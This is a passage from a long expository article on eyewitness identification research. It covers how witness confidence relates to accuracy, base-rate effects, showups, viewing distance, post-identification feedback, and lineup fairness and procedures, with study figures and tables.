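| 70–80 | 219 | 20 | 143 | 92% | 57% |
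| 0–60 | 262 | 65 | 474 | 80% | 33% |

At high confidence, the two measures give

$$\frac{414}{414+9}\approx 98\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{414}{414+9+60}\approx 86\%.$$

Both figures are right, but they measure different things. The 86% shows that highly confident witnesses were somewhat overconfident about their memories. The 98% shows how much the police could trust a confident choice of the suspect. It is higher because most of the confident mistakes were choices of people the police knew to be innocent.

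This accuracy depends heavily on the fillers, whom the police know to be innocent. If the police had treated all six people as suspects, the 60 filler choices would have put innocent people at risk, and only 86% of the confident identifications would have been correct. Some real lineups have consisted entirely of suspects, including the first one that Thompson saw.

Police who acted only on high-confidence identifications would also miss many culprits. Witnesses confidently identified the guilty suspect in only 30% of the lineups that contained one. The police would ignore another 481 correct identifications to avoid about 85 identifications of innocent suspects.

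The Houston and laboratory results support each other, since one study has real witnesses and the other has known culprits. But they aren't independent confirmations of the 97% figure, because both calculations assume that an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than a filler does, and the agreement between them doesn't show that the assumption is true. If half of the 52 confident mistakes in the target-absent lineups had been identifications of the innocent suspect, instead of one-sixth, accuracy would drop from 98% to 94%.

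### What happens when guilty suspects are rare

The laboratory figures also depend on the base rate, which the experimenters set at about one half. To see what would happen in other settings, let $\pi$ be the share of lineups that contain the culprit. Let $h$ be the chance that a witness confidently chooses a guilty suspect who is present, and $f$ the chance that a witness confidently chooses an innocent one. Then

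$$\text{suspect-identification accuracy}=\frac{\pi h}{\pi h+(1-\pi)f}.$$

In the experiment, $h=414/1390$, or 29.8%, and $f=9/1383$, or 0.65%. Witnesses were therefore about 46 times as likely to confidently choose a guilty suspect as an innocent one. Suppose 10% of 10,000 lineups contain the culprit. Witnesses would confidently choose about 298 of the 1,000 guilty suspects and 59 of the 9,000 innocent ones, so about 84% of those choices would be correct. The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates and levels of confidence.

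| Lineups with a guilty suspect | High confidence | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 92% | 80% |
| 35% | 96% | 85% | 68% |
| 10% | 84% | 55% | 31% |
| 1% | 32% | 10% | 4% |

The witnesses are equally good in every row. At Houston's estimated base rate of 35%, high-confidence identifications remain quite accurate, while the accuracy of low-confidence ones drops much more. At 1%, even a highly confident identification is probably wrong.

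Few police forces would run 100 lineups to find one culprit, since detectives usually have some reason to suspect a person before they arrange a lineup. A camera that checks every passer-by against a photograph of one wanted person has no such reason, and its base rate could be far below 1%. A system as good as these witnesses, with the same 46-to-1 ratio, would then produce mostly false alarms even when it was highly confident. (This is an analogy from the arithmetic, not a test of any machine.)

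The calculation also assumes that $h$ and $f$ stay the same as the base rate changes. They might not, because witnesses who learn that the culprit is rarely present could become more cautious.

### One suspect shown alone

In a showup, the police show the witness a single suspect, usually soon after the crime and near the scene. Because there are no fillers whom a mistaken witness might pick instead, a showup is the closest police equivalent of an agent that compares a face with one photograph on file. Earlier research on live showups generally found that high-confidence identifications were 75% to 90% accurate, lower than for good lineups.

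Mickes, Amendola and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups*, got better results. At a science festival in Bristol, 229 visitors watched an actor for ten seconds from 12 feet away. About five minutes later, they saw either the same actor or a different one of the same sex and race, in different clothes. When participants said that this was "definitely" the person they had seen, they were right 72 times out of 72. When they were less sure, they were right 29 times out of 36. Confident rejections were correct 92% of the time.

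The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because only 109 people saw the wrong actor. Even if the true rate of confident false identifications were 1%, a sample of that size would contain none about a third of the time. That error rate would hardly matter if half of the suspects were guilty, but it would matter a great deal if guilty suspects were rare. The task was also fairly easy, with a good view and a short delay.

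The researchers then examined 153 real showups from Denver and Hartford, Connecticut. They couldn't know who was guilty, so two former prosecutors rated the strength of the other evidence from 1 to 5. The researchers treated suspects with ratings of 4 or 5 as probably guilty and those with 1 or 2 as probably innocent, and left out 11 cases in between. They also sorted the witnesses' own words into four levels of confidence.

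Of the witnesses who said "definitely", 72 picked a suspect with strong evidence against him and 7 picked a suspect with weak evidence against him. The counts were 35 and 1 for "probably", and 4 and 6 for "possibly". When witnesses rejected the suspect, the evidence against him was strong in 4 cases and weak in 13. Identifications made with "possibly" were clearly less trustworthy than the others, but there was no sign that "definitely" was better than "probably".

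Like the lineup results, these numbers depend on base rates. The evidence was strong in 72 of the 79 cases where the witness said "definitely" (91%), but it was also strong in 81% of all the rated cases, including the rejections. Witnesses said "definitely" in 63% of the strong cases and 26% of the weak ones. If strong and weak cases had been equally common, the same rates would give an accuracy of only 71%.

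The proxy could make the witnesses look more or less accurate than they were. A guilty suspect may leave little evidence, so a correct identification would count as a mistake. On the other hand, the prosecutors' files included the outcome of each case, which a confident witness may have influenced. The study is good evidence that confidence is informative about accuracy in real showups, but I wouldn't use it to estimate a precise error rate for witnesses who say "definitely".

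### How quickly witnesses decide, and what they say

Accurate witnesses also tend to decide faster. Mickes and colleagues timed their festival visitors from the moment the actor appeared and found that quicker identifications were generally more accurate. Other researchers have found the same with lineups and with photographs of single suspects, and the most accurate identifications were both fast and confident. This is probably because a strong memory produces a match almost at once, while a witness with a weak memory has to compare and reason. Thompson's five minutes of hesitation would have been a warning even without a statement of her confidence.

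Speed is harder to use in practice. Neither Denver nor Hartford recorded response times consistently, and officers explained that witnesses sometimes start talking before the formal questions begin. Speed also doesn't obviously carry over to machines. A program that performs the same calculations on every pair of faces takes about the same time whether the match is easy or hard. A model that can reason for longer about difficult images might behave more like a witness, but its developers would have to test that.

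Witnesses' explanations of their identifications can also help in judging accuracy. One witness might say that she simply recognised the man, while another might point to his eyebrows. Ayala and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test whether such statements help other people tell accurate identifications from mistaken ones.

People don't always interpret these reasons well. They tend to trust a highly confident witness less when the witness explains the choice by mentioning a facial feature. Palo Alto University's *AI and Eyewitness Testimony* summarises research by Lauren Kelso and colleagues on this bias, called the featural justification effect. The researchers tested whether software that assesses witnesses' statements could correct it.

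*Can AI-Assistance Improve Evaluations of Eyewitness Lineup Identifications?* describes experiments in which advice from software eliminated the bias in evaluating identifications for some participants, depending on how useful they thought the advice was. In a further experiment, people could distinguish correct identifications from incorrect ones to some extent without help, and the advice made them better at it when witnesses had mentioned a feature or said that they recognised the person. *AI assistance improves people's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect eyewitness lineup identifications* (Kelso, Dobolyi and colleagues, 2025) also reports an overall improvement. The software judges the witness's account and leaves the identification to human memory, so its success is little evidence about whether a machine could judge its own matches.

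## Where does the link between confidence and accuracy break down?

Good police procedure can't make up for a witness's poor view of the culprit. Psychologists agree that a poor view leads to more mistakes overall, but they disagree about whether it makes the most confident witnesses less accurate. Some people also misjudge how reliable their memories are, and a stranger's remark or a photograph online can distort a witness's memory or confidence before anyone records either.

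### Likelihood ratio theory

In 2014 the American Psychological Association told a Pennsylvania court that people's ability to identify faces starts to decline at about 25 feet and nearly disappears by about 150. According to Deffenbacher's 1980 "optimality hypothesis", confidence also becomes less informative when witnesses see poorly, because they often give the same confidence rating to a right choice and a wrong one.

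Semmler, Dunn and colleagues (2018), in *The role of estimator variables in eyewitness identification*, proposed a different account, based on research into how people recognise items from a list. In this account, witnesses have some idea of how good their view was, and those who saw badly need a stronger match before they say they are sure. Their confident identifications are therefore rare but still accurate.

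The theory takes its name from the quantity that witnesses are supposed to track, which is how much more likely a match of a given strength is if the suspect is guilty than if he is innocent. Put the peak of the curve for innocent suspects at 0 and the peak for guilty ones at $d'$, and give both curves a standard deviation of 1. For a match of strength $x$, the ratio is then

$$LR(x)=\frac{f(x\mid\text{guilty})}{f(x\mid\text{innocent})}=e^{\,d'x-d'^2/2}.$$

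Suppose a witness says "I'm sure" only when this ratio is at least $k$. The line for high confidence then sits at

$$x=\frac{d'}{2}+\frac{\ln k}{d'}.$$

With $k=20$, the line is at 2.5 when $d'=2$ and moves up to 3.5 when $d'=1$. The table compares a witness who moves the line this way with one who leaves it at 2.5, assuming that each witness judges one face at a time and that half of the suspects are guilty.

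| $d'$ | Line moves: guilty suspects confidently identified | Line moves: confident identifications correct | Line stays: guilty suspects confidently identified | Line stays: confident identifications correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 98% | 31% | 98% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 96% | 6.7% | 91% |
| 0.29 | practically none | – | 1.4% | 69% |

The witness who moves the line for high confidence gives up nearly all confident identifications but loses little accuracy. The line for choosing anyone at all should move the other way. If a witness picks the suspect whenever guilt is more likely than innocence, then $k=1$ and this line sits at $d'/2$, which falls as the view gets worse. Wixted and Mickes found both shifts in Ayala and colleagues' experiment. As the simulated distance grew, participants needed less evidence to choose someone and more to be highly confident.

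People may not always adjust this well. In the experiment with degraded photographs described earlier, average confidence was still 77% when accuracy had fallen to chance. But those participants were comparing photographs, not remembering a face, and an average doesn't show how accurate the most confident answers were.

### Confident witnesses at long distances

In Ayala and colleagues' study, participants made more than 400 high-confidence suspect identifications at a simulated distance of 10 feet (about a third of participants) but only 33 at 210 feet (fewer than 3%). High-confidence identifications remained very accurate at the four shorter distances, but their accuracy fell to 89% at 210 feet. This pattern is close to what likelihood ratio theory predicts.

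A similar experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues in 2020 supported the theory less well. The researchers randomly assigned 3,762 participants to simulated distances of 3, 10 or 20 metres. Wixted and Mickes estimated the key numbers from the published tables and graphs. At 3 metres, participants made about 121 high-confidence suspect identifications, of which about 97% were correct. At 20 metres, where $d'$ was only 0.29, they made 19, of which 63% were correct.

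If the identifications are treated as simple counts, the rough 95% intervals for accuracy are 73% to 95% for the 33 identifications at 210 feet and 41% to 81% for the 19 at 20 metres. Neither interval includes 97%, so accuracy probably fell in both experiments. But 19 identifications are too few to tell whether accuracy at 20 metres fell to about 50% or only to 80%.

Wixted and Mickes suggest that a few participants who weren't taking the task seriously could have had a large effect on so small a number. Their estimates allow a rough check. If 63% of the 19 suspect identifications were correct, about 7 were of innocent suspects. That figure was estimated as one-sixth of all confident choices from lineups without the culprit, so about 42 people must have made such a choice at 20 metres. The same calculation gives only 20 to 25 people at 3 metres, in a group of similar size. Random assignment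 should have spread careless participants evenly, so they could account for perhaps half of the confident mistakes at 20 metres. The rest probably came from people who were confident despite having seen very little.

As distance increased from 3 to 20 metres, confident mistakes roughly doubled, while confident correct identifications fell from about 117 to 12. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the fall in correct identifications.

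Wixted and Mickes stress that only 1.6% of the participants at 20 metres confidently identified a suspect. That figure is useful to a police force estimating how many confident mistakes to expect, but not to an innocent man whom a witness has already picked with high confidence.

The strength of the memory probably predicts where confidence stops being informative better than distance does. Nyman and colleagues tested 1,588 people outdoors in good light, with live people to identify, and found that confidence remained a good guide to accuracy up to 40 metres, twice the distance at which it failed for Lockamyeir's participants. Mickes and Wixted accept that the relationship must break down at some low level of $d'$, but they have not said what level, so they can explain away any failure by saying that the memories were too weak.

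### Poor views in real cases

Giacona and colleagues concluded from the Houston lineups that a poor view makes even confident witnesses less accurate. The lineups should have been a hard test, because most of the robberies involved a weapon and most of the identifications were of someone of a different race from the witness. The researchers divided the cases by how many problems, such as poor light or a short look, had affected the witness's view. When confident witnesses chose someone, those with a good view chose the suspect about 87% of the time, compared with 71% for those with a poor view.

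Wixted and Mickes replied that this measure counts filler choices as errors. In Ayala and colleagues' data, confident participants chose the suspect 88% of the time at the two shortest distances and 73% of the time at the next two, almost the same as in Houston. But the suspects they chose were guilty 98% and 96% of the time, respectively, so the share of choices that fall on the suspect can drop a lot while the share of chosen suspects who are guilty hardly changes.

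This answer is reassuring for police who use fair lineups, but less so about the witnesses themselves. At 210 feet, nearly half of the confident choices were of fillers, so many participants were confident but wrong. Because the lineups included fillers, most of those mistakes did not fall on a suspect.

Real witnesses may also do better than participants in these experiments because someone who hardly saw the robber can tell the police so, and may never view a lineup. The participants did not have that option.

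### A theft in virtual reality

In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) tried to make the crime more realistic by showing 1,055 children and adults a theft through a virtual reality headset. Two men approached a woman on a park bench, each took one of her bags, and they ran off in opposite directions. The thieves were in view for either 6 or 34 seconds. Participants then saw two lineups, one for each thief, but only one lineup included its thief. They rated their confidence on a four-point scale illustrated with emojis.

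Memory was very weak in every group, with $d'$ between 0.14 and 0.66. The longer view made no significant difference, so the experiment doesn't compare good and bad views as intended. In a sample of the recordings, participants kept the thieves in view nearly all the time. The researchers suggest that the headset's resolution, the second thief or the distractions of a realistic scene may explain these results.

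The published counts show how differently the age groups used the top rating, "very sure".

| Age | Lineups where participants were "very sure" | Accuracy of "very sure" suspect identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 5–8 | 311 of 969 (32%) | about 52% |
| 9–13 | 77 of 714 (11%) | about 70% |
| 18–35 | 15 of 426 (4%) | too few to calculate |

The adults rarely said they were very sure, as likelihood ratio theory predicts for people with weak memories. They were very sure of only eight choices, all of them wrong, though five were fillers picked from lineups that included the real thief. Eight choices are too few to show how accurate confident adults are. The youngest children had the weakest memories but used the top rating most often, so they clearly didn't adjust their confidence to the strength of their memories.

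The 70% figure for the older children is very uncertain, because it is based on six correct identifications and 15 mistaken choices from lineups without the thief. The researchers had planned to collect 30 to 40 high-confidence identifications in each group, but stopped early when they realised this would take years. The experiment is good evidence that "very sure" means little from a young child with a poor memory of a face, but not that confident adults become unreliable.

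### People who misjudge their own memories

Young children's confident identifications are more accurate when they have seen the culprit well. Winsor and colleagues tested children under good conditions and found that high-confidence identifications were 87% accurate at ages 4 to 6, 91% at 7 to 9 and 97% at 10 to 17. The youngest group's confident identifications are still useful to an investigator, but about one in eight is wrong. Keast and colleagues found that children aged 10 to 14 were more overconfident than adults, and that asking them to think about what might have harmed their memory of the culprit didn't correct this.

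Some adults are also poor judges of their own accuracy. *Convicting with confidence?* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) describes research by Grabman and colleagues in which people with weak face recognition were right only about 60% of the time when they said they were 100% sure. Among people who were excellent at recognising faces, confidence was strongly linked to accuracy. Police don't usually know how good a witness is with faces, but they could find out with a short test.

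The evidence on race is less clear. People tend to recognise faces of their own race better than faces of other races, so seeing a culprit of another race is in some ways like having a bad view. Töredi, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Does Eyewitness Confidence Calibration Vary by Target Race?*, showed 202 White and 203 Asian participants four short videos of thefts, two with a White thief and two with an Asian thief. After each video, they viewed a lineup one face at a time.

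White participants found the White faces easier to recognise. When they were more than 90% confident, the interval for their accuracy was 95% to 99% with White thieves and 82% to 93% with the Asian thief. This supports the optimality hypothesis, since the participants didn't lower their confidence enough to account for the harder task. Asian participants, perhaps because most of them lived in the United States, recognised White and Asian faces about equally well, so their results couldn't be used to test the hypothesis.

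The comparison depends on a single Asian thief, because Töredi and colleagues discarded the other one's lineup as biased. Both of the original Asian lineups had fewer plausible faces than the White ones. Three overall measures of calibration showed no significant difference between White and Asian faces. They also report that earlier research found a similar link between confidence and accuracy for White and Black faces when participants were highly confident. Töredi and colleagues' result is a reason to test more faces, but it isn't enough to determine how much a court should discount a confident identification across races.

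### Feedback after the choice

A witness's confidence can also change after the choice, even if the memory behind it doesn't. Wells and Bradfield (1998) studied the effect of telling witnesses that they chose correctly, and many experiments since have found that such remarks raise confidence.

*Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups* (Bell, Menne and Buchner, 2026) measured how feedback affects confidence in right and wrong choices. The 1,565 participants watched a video of four football fans attacking a man at a bus station, then viewed a lineup for each attacker. After each decision, they saw a randomly chosen message that either praised them and said that most people had agreed, or said that most people had answered differently. They then rated their confidence. The table shows the number of suspect identifications with confidence ratings above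 70%.

| | After negative feedback | After positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspect | 242 | 375 |
| Innocent suspect | 35 | 109 |
| Share correct | 87% | 77% |

Confident identifications of innocent suspects tripled, while those of guilty suspects rose by about half, probably because people who had guessed had no clear memory to weigh against the feedback. Bell and colleagues used a statistical model to separate witnesses who recognised the culprit from those who guessed. High confidence was 72% as common after negative feedback as after positive feedback among witnesses who recognised the culprit, but only 24% as common among those who guessed and chose someone.

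The experiment had no group without feedback, so it can't show how much of the difference came from praise and how much from discouragement. Each participant also received both kinds of feedback, and the contrast may have been more striking than a single remark from a police officer would be.

The same data give reason to question the accuracy figures from the experiments on distance. Bell and colleagues' lineups without the culprit each included a designated innocent suspect, who was the culprit in a video that the participant hadn't seen. Participants picked these suspects in 25% of their mistaken choices, compared with the 17% expected if all six people in a lineup were equally likely to be chosen. The figures for long distances depend on the assumption that innocent suspects receive one-sixth of such choices. If the lineups in those experiments were similarly unfair, confident witnesses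 were less accurate than the published figures suggest.

### Repeated tests and lookalikes

Witnesses who have identified someone once are more likely to pick the same person again, whether or not they were right the first time. Psychologists call this commitment. *Digital Detectives* (Elphick, Philpot and colleagues, 2021) cites a field study in which witnesses who had identified a suspect in the street chose him again in a later lineup in 84% of cases. Many of those suspects were presumably guilty, so the figure doesn't measure commitment alone. But it means the second identification adds little to the first. A witness may remember the face from the earlier identification instead of from the crime, and feel more certain as a result.

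Witnesses can now create this problem themselves by searching social media for the culprit. Elphick and colleagues showed 285 people a video of a man stealing a handbag in a bar. Some then browsed a mock social network that included the thief's profile, others browsed one that included a man who looked like him, and the rest did something else. A week later, they all viewed a lineup of six photographs.

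When the thief was in the lineup, 45% of those who had seen his profile picked him, the same share as among those who had seen no profiles. Only 5 of the 45 people (11%) who had seen the lookalike picked the thief, none of them with high confidence. More than half of this group rejected the whole lineup. The lookalike's face seems to have interfered with their memory of the thief.

The greater danger is that a witness will pick the lookalike. In lineups that included him but not the thief, 10 of the 42 people who had seen his profile chose him, compared with 4 of the 44 who had seen no profiles. The researchers found no significant effect, but with numbers this small they could easily have missed a real one. They also used only one thief and one lookalike, so another pair of faces might give quite different results.

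The setting can have a similar effect when the police show a witness a single suspect. In a field experiment described by Mickes and colleagues, the suspect stood beside a police officer and held his hands as if handcuffed. Witnesses were highly confident in half of their mistaken identifications, compared with 27% in laboratory tests with live suspects.

### What should courts make of a confident witness?

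Critics of the newer research worry that courts will take the finding that confident witnesses can be accurate as proof that a particular confident witness is right. Berkowitz and colleagues object to what they call the "confidence trumps all" message. They cite a 2019 New York trial where Wixted testified that confidence on the first test was the most important sign of whether an identification was reliable.

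Much of the argument concerns people whom DNA evidence later cleared. Garrett, one of the critics, obtained the trial records for 161 cases with mistaken witnesses. In 64 of them, the witness had at first picked a filler, another suspect or nobody. In 34, witnesses admitted at trial that they had been unsure at first. In total, 91 cases had at least one of these warning signs or a witness who said they had never seen the culprit's face.

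Wixted and his co-authors took these records as evidence that mistaken witnesses had usually lacked confidence at first. The critics reply that nobody knows how confident most of them were. The police had recorded the whole identification procedure in only four of the 161 cases, and witnesses at trial may misremember how sure they first felt. The absence of such a warning sign from 70 trial records doesn't show whether those witnesses were confident or hesitant.

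*In the DNA Exoneration Cases, Eyewitness Memory Was Not the Problem*, a 2018 reply to earlier critics, argues that these cases show how reliable a first test can be. A witness who picks someone else, or nobody, gives the police reason to doubt their suspect's guilt. The reply supports good procedures but denies that memory must be unreliable whenever the police don't follow them.

In a 2018 paper quoted by Berkowitz and colleagues, Wixted and colleagues claimed that no witness in Garrett's cases had been "both mistaken and highly confident". Wixted's team later found a few first identifications among exonerations that were confident but mistaken, which contradict the claim if it is taken as a general rule.

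Wixted and Mickes now say that their findings don't mean "confidence trumps all", and that courts should also consider other factors, such as how quickly the witness decided. They still think the experiments on very poor views involve too few confident witnesses to guide expert testimony. That objection is partly fair, but the same lack of data makes it hard to assure a jury that confidence remains trustworthy after a very poor view. The dispute continued in 2022 with *Doing right by the eyewitness evidence* and a further reply from the critics, Garrett, Berkowitz and Loftus, in *Eyewitness Confidence May Not Be Ready for the Courts*.

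In 2018, *Rethinking the Confident Eyewitness* raised the further question of how often real cases meet the conditions under which confidence is informative. Berkowitz and colleagues found that in 321 of 703 exonerations involving mistaken witnesses, a witness's memory first led the police to the innocent person. Some witnesses had noticed him in the street or knew him by sight from a shop. The critics give the example of a shop assistant who is punched by a customer, sees a mugshot in a newspaper and takes it to the police, convinced it shows the attacker. Even if the police then held a fair lineup and recorded the assistant's confidence at once, that confidence would mostly reflect how well the assistant remembered the newspaper.

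## Which identification procedures reduce errors, and why do they work?

Police control how they test a witness's memory, but not how well the witness saw the crime. In 2020 six psychologists, including Gary Wells and John Wixted, drew up nine recommendations for the American Psychology-Law Society. Four date from 1998 and ask police to choose fillers who fit the witness's description, warn the witness that the culprit may be absent, use an administrator who doesn't know which person is the suspect, and record the witness's confidence. The five newer ones ask police to interview the witness before the lineup, have evidence against a suspect before showing him to anyone, film the procedure, test a witness's memory of a suspect only once, and avoid showups where possible.

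In a talk summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups*, Wells compares a lineup to an experiment. The police hypothesise that their suspect is the culprit, and the witness is the participant. Lineups can therefore go wrong in the same ways as experiments, such as when the person running one hints at the answer.

Some recommended procedures improve discriminability, meaning that witnesses become better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. Others only make witnesses more reluctant to choose anyone, which prevents false identifications but lets more culprits go. For years many psychologists treated more reluctant witnesses as better ones, and police forces across the United States adopted a type of lineup that may be slightly worse than the one it replaced.

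### One suspect among fillers

According to *Assessment of Bias in Police Lineups*, the core rule is that a lineup should contain only one suspect and at least five fillers, chosen so that the suspect doesn't stand out. In 11 field studies covering 6,734 real lineups, witnesses chose the suspect about 41% of the time, a filler 24% and nobody 35%. Choosing a filler is a known error because fillers are not suspects. Witnesses made about 1,600 of these errors, so at least 37% of those who chose someone were wrong.

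Some witnesses must have picked suspects by mistake too. If the lineups were fair and the witnesses who picked fillers were guessing, about 320 other witnesses picked the suspect by guessing, which is 12% of all the suspect identifications, though some of those suspects were guilty. Larger lineups would reduce this number. British lineups usually have nine faces, so a random guess hits the suspect 11% of the time, compared with 17% in a six-face lineup.

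Menne, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data*, say that good fillers draw mistaken choices away from an innocent suspect. This works only if the fillers are plausible. Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016), in *Unfair lineups make witnesses more likely to confuse innocent and guilty suspects*, tested what happens when they aren't. They showed 8,925 people a short video of a crime committed by a man with a distinctive facial feature, then showed them a lineup of six eight minutes later. In the unfair lineups, only the suspect had the feature. The researchers made the other lineups fair by adding the feature to every face, blurring that part of every face, or covering it with a black rectangle. All three methods worked about equally well.

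| | Fair lineups | Suspect stands out |
|---|---|---|
| **Culprit absent:** chose the innocent suspect | 9% | 36% |
| chose a filler | 44–46% | 22% |
| chose nobody | 45–47% | 43% |
| **Culprit present:** chose the culprit | 28–31% | 57% |
| chose a filler | 34–36% | 19% |
| chose nobody | 35–37% | 25% |

When the culprit was absent, the share of people who chose nobody hardly changed. The distinctive feature moved choices from the fillers to the innocent suspect. The gap between 9% and 36% may be somewhat exaggerated, because the 9% rests on the usual assumption that an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than a filler does.

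Witnesses also identified nearly twice as many culprits from unfair lineups, which could tempt police to use them. But if half of the suspects were guilty, only 61% of suspect identifications from unfair lineups would be correct, compared with about 76% from fair ones.

### Ignoring what everyone shares

The unfair lineups might have produced less accurate identifications only because people were readier to pick the suspect. Colloff and colleagues checked this with receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which plots the share of guilty suspects identified against the share of innocent suspects identified. The first point on the curve counts only the most confident identifications, and each later point adds the next level of confidence. A higher curve means that witnesses identify more culprits for the same rate of false identifications, however willing they are to choose.

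For false identification rates between 0 and 9%, the area under the curve was 0.015 to 0.016 for the fair lineups and 0.008 for the unfair ones. Guessing would give about 0.004, so people who saw fair lineups beat guessing by roughly three times as much as people who saw unfair ones. The unfair lineups made people worse at distinguishing the culprit from an innocent man.

Diagnostic feature detection, a theory Wixted and Mickes proposed in 2014, offers an explanation. In 1986 a woman described her attacker as a white man with a full beard and reddish-blond hair in an afro style. The police showed her a lineup containing Leonard Callace, who had a full beard but straight hair, and five men who had only moustaches. She picked Callace, and he spent six years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. Any suspect who fitted the description would have had a full beard, so Callace's beard couldn't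 show whether he was the attacker, but his hair could have. According to the theory, if all six men had had beards, she would have been more likely to ignore the beards and look at other features.

Colloff and colleagues also found that identifications from the unfair lineups were less accurate at every level of confidence. People apparently didn't realise that the feature was misleading them, so they didn't lower their confidence.

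The two explanations have different implications for machines, although this is only an argument by analogy. Fillers would absorb some of the mistakes of any system that picks from a set of candidates. But a program that scores each face separately can't use the other faces to determine which features to ignore.

### When fillers are too similar

A lineup of identical siblings would be useless, because even a witness with a perfect memory couldn't pick out the culprit. Carlson, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Lineup fairness*, used diagnostic feature detection to predict how performance should decline as the faces become more alike. Suppose a witness remembers three features of the culprit. Each adds 1, on average, to the strength of the match with a guilty suspect, for a total of 3. An innocent suspect gets 1 for each feature he shares with the culprit and 0 for each of the others. If he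 shares $s$ features, discriminability is

$$d_a=\frac{3-s}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2_{\text{guilty}}+\sigma^2_{\text{innocent}})/2}},$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the match. (This is a version of $d'$ for curves of different widths.) With the variances that the researchers assumed, $d_a$ is 1.55 when the innocent suspect shares none of the three features, 1.0 when he shares one and 0.48 when he shares two.

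They then showed 100 students lineups of computer-generated faces that were identical except for one, two or three features. As predicted, the students did worst when only one feature differed. The faces had no hair and were far more alike than real fillers would be, so the experiment is a better test of the theory than of police practice.

It is usually better to choose fillers who fit the witness's description of the culprit, because fillers chosen for their resemblance to the suspect can look too much like him. Matching fillers to the suspect can also cause the backfire effect, which Gronlund, Mickes and colleagues (2015) describe in *Conducting an Eyewitness Lineup*. If police suspect an innocent man because he fits the description, and then pick fillers because they resemble him, he may look more like the culprit than any of the fillers do, and so stand out.

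In a second experiment by Carlson and colleagues, which used real faces and a nationwide sample, participants did better when fillers matched the description. But this advantage has shrunk over the years as researchers have retested it. *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity* points out that witnesses often leave out important details and that faces are hard to put into words. When a description lacks detail, researchers recommend also matching fillers to the suspect's general characteristics, such as age, sex and race.

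The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025) describes a laboratory study in which participants did best when the fillers shared the features in the description but otherwise looked unlike the suspect. A very large photo database can make this harder, because it tends to supply fillers who closely resemble the suspect, and witnesses then pick fillers more often.

Menne and colleagues found that the usual test of a lineup's fairness, which asks people who didn't see the crime to pick out the suspect, can be misleading. German law requires police to alter fillers' photographs so that nobody can recognise them, which can leave the suspect's picture as the only unaltered one. People who hadn't seen the crime picked the suspect more often when the fillers were altered. But those who had seen it, and who received ordinary instructions, showed no such bias because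 they were looking for the culprit rather than an odd photograph.

### Warning that the culprit may be absent

A witness may assume the police wouldn't arrange a lineup without the culprit. In 1981 Malpass and Devine found that people chose someone from a lineup without the culprit more often when the instructions implied he was there and the answer sheet had no option to say he wasn't.

Even warned witnesses find it hard to notice that the culprit is missing. Wells and his colleagues staged a crime for 200 separate witnesses and told all of them that the culprit might not be in the lineup. Of the 100 witnesses whose lineup included him, 54% picked him, 25% picked an innocent person and 21% picked nobody. For the other 100, the researchers removed him without replacing him. If everyone who would have picked him had noticed his absence and picked nobody, about 75% would have rejected the lineup.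 Only 32% did, and the other 68% picked an innocent person.

The warning mainly makes witnesses stricter about choosing and doesn't improve their memory. Early experiments suggested that it prevented false identifications without losing any correct ones. But the psychologist Steven Clark later showed, as Carlson and colleagues explain, that warnings, more similar fillers and sequential lineups all tend to reduce both correct and false identifications. Some of the lost correct identifications were probably lucky guesses, which a court shouldn't rely on anyway, so the warning is still worth giving.

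Under a more radical proposal, the witness would judge only how closely each face resembles the remembered one, and a statistical procedure would determine whether the resemblance was strong enough for an identification. The National Academies consider the laboratory results promising, but researchers still have to test the method in real cases.

### An administrator who doesn't know the suspect

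An officer who knows which photograph shows the suspect can give it away with a glance or a change of posture, without meaning to. According to Palo Alto University's *Foresight in Blind Line-up Procedures*, such cues mainly affect witnesses who would otherwise have picked a filler, so they undo the protection that fillers provide. Suppose the culprit is absent, and 10% of witnesses would pick the suspect and 50% a filler. If the officer's cues shift just one-fifth of the filler choices to the suspect, false identifications double, even though no more witnesses choose someone. (These figures are invented.)

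If the suspect is guilty, the same cues produce more correct identifications, but those identifications reflect the officer's existing belief rather than the witness's memory.

An officer's knowledge can also affect the written record. Research summarised by the Association for Psychological Science found that officers who know who the suspect is are more likely to treat a tentative remark as a positive identification when it is about the suspect than when it is about a filler. For example, an officer might record "It might be number four" as an identification only if number four is the suspect.

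For a long time there was little direct evidence for blind administration. Phillips and colleagues found in a 1999 experiment that it reduced false identifications when witnesses saw the photographs one at a time, but not when they saw them together. In 2009 Greathouse and Kovera found that witnesses identified more guilty suspects for each innocent one when the administrator didn't know who the suspect was, while Clark and colleagues showed that blind testing doesn't prevent every kind of influence. Gronlund and colleagues concluded in 2015 that the case for it rested more on the history of blind testing in other sciences than on lineup experiments. The National Academies now call it highly effective. Even if its benefits turn out to be smaller than that suggests, it is a precaution that requires few resources.

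### Recording confidence at once and testing only once

Immediately after a witness makes a choice, police should ask how sure the witness is, because they may not be able to recover the original answer later. In another of Wells's experiments, participants viewed a lineup that didn't include the culprit. Some then heard, "Good, you identified the suspect." When the researchers asked how certain they had been when they chose, 45% of them said they had been positive or nearly positive, compared with 11% of those who had heard nothing. In a case Wells advised on, detectives applauded when the witness pointed to their suspect.

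As in Ronald Cotton's case, the victim's confidence grew before Uriah Courtney's trial for sexual assault. The victim first said that Courtney's photograph was "most similar" and was 60% confident. In court, the victim said, "I will never forget what he looks like." The lineup was also poor. Both witnesses had described a man with a goatee, but only two of the five fillers had facial hair, and the officer knew which photograph was Courtney's. Courtney served eight years of a life sentence before DNA evidence cleared him.

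Most American police forces now record a witness's confidence, at least after lineups. Amendola, Valdovinos Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide Survey of Policies and Practices in Eyewitness Identification*, received answers from 187 agencies. 84% recorded confidence after photo lineups, but only 72% after showups, down from 85% in a 2013 survey. Over half didn't know about the newer research linking initial confidence to accuracy. Only 22% of the agencies contacted replied, so the national figures could be higher or lower.

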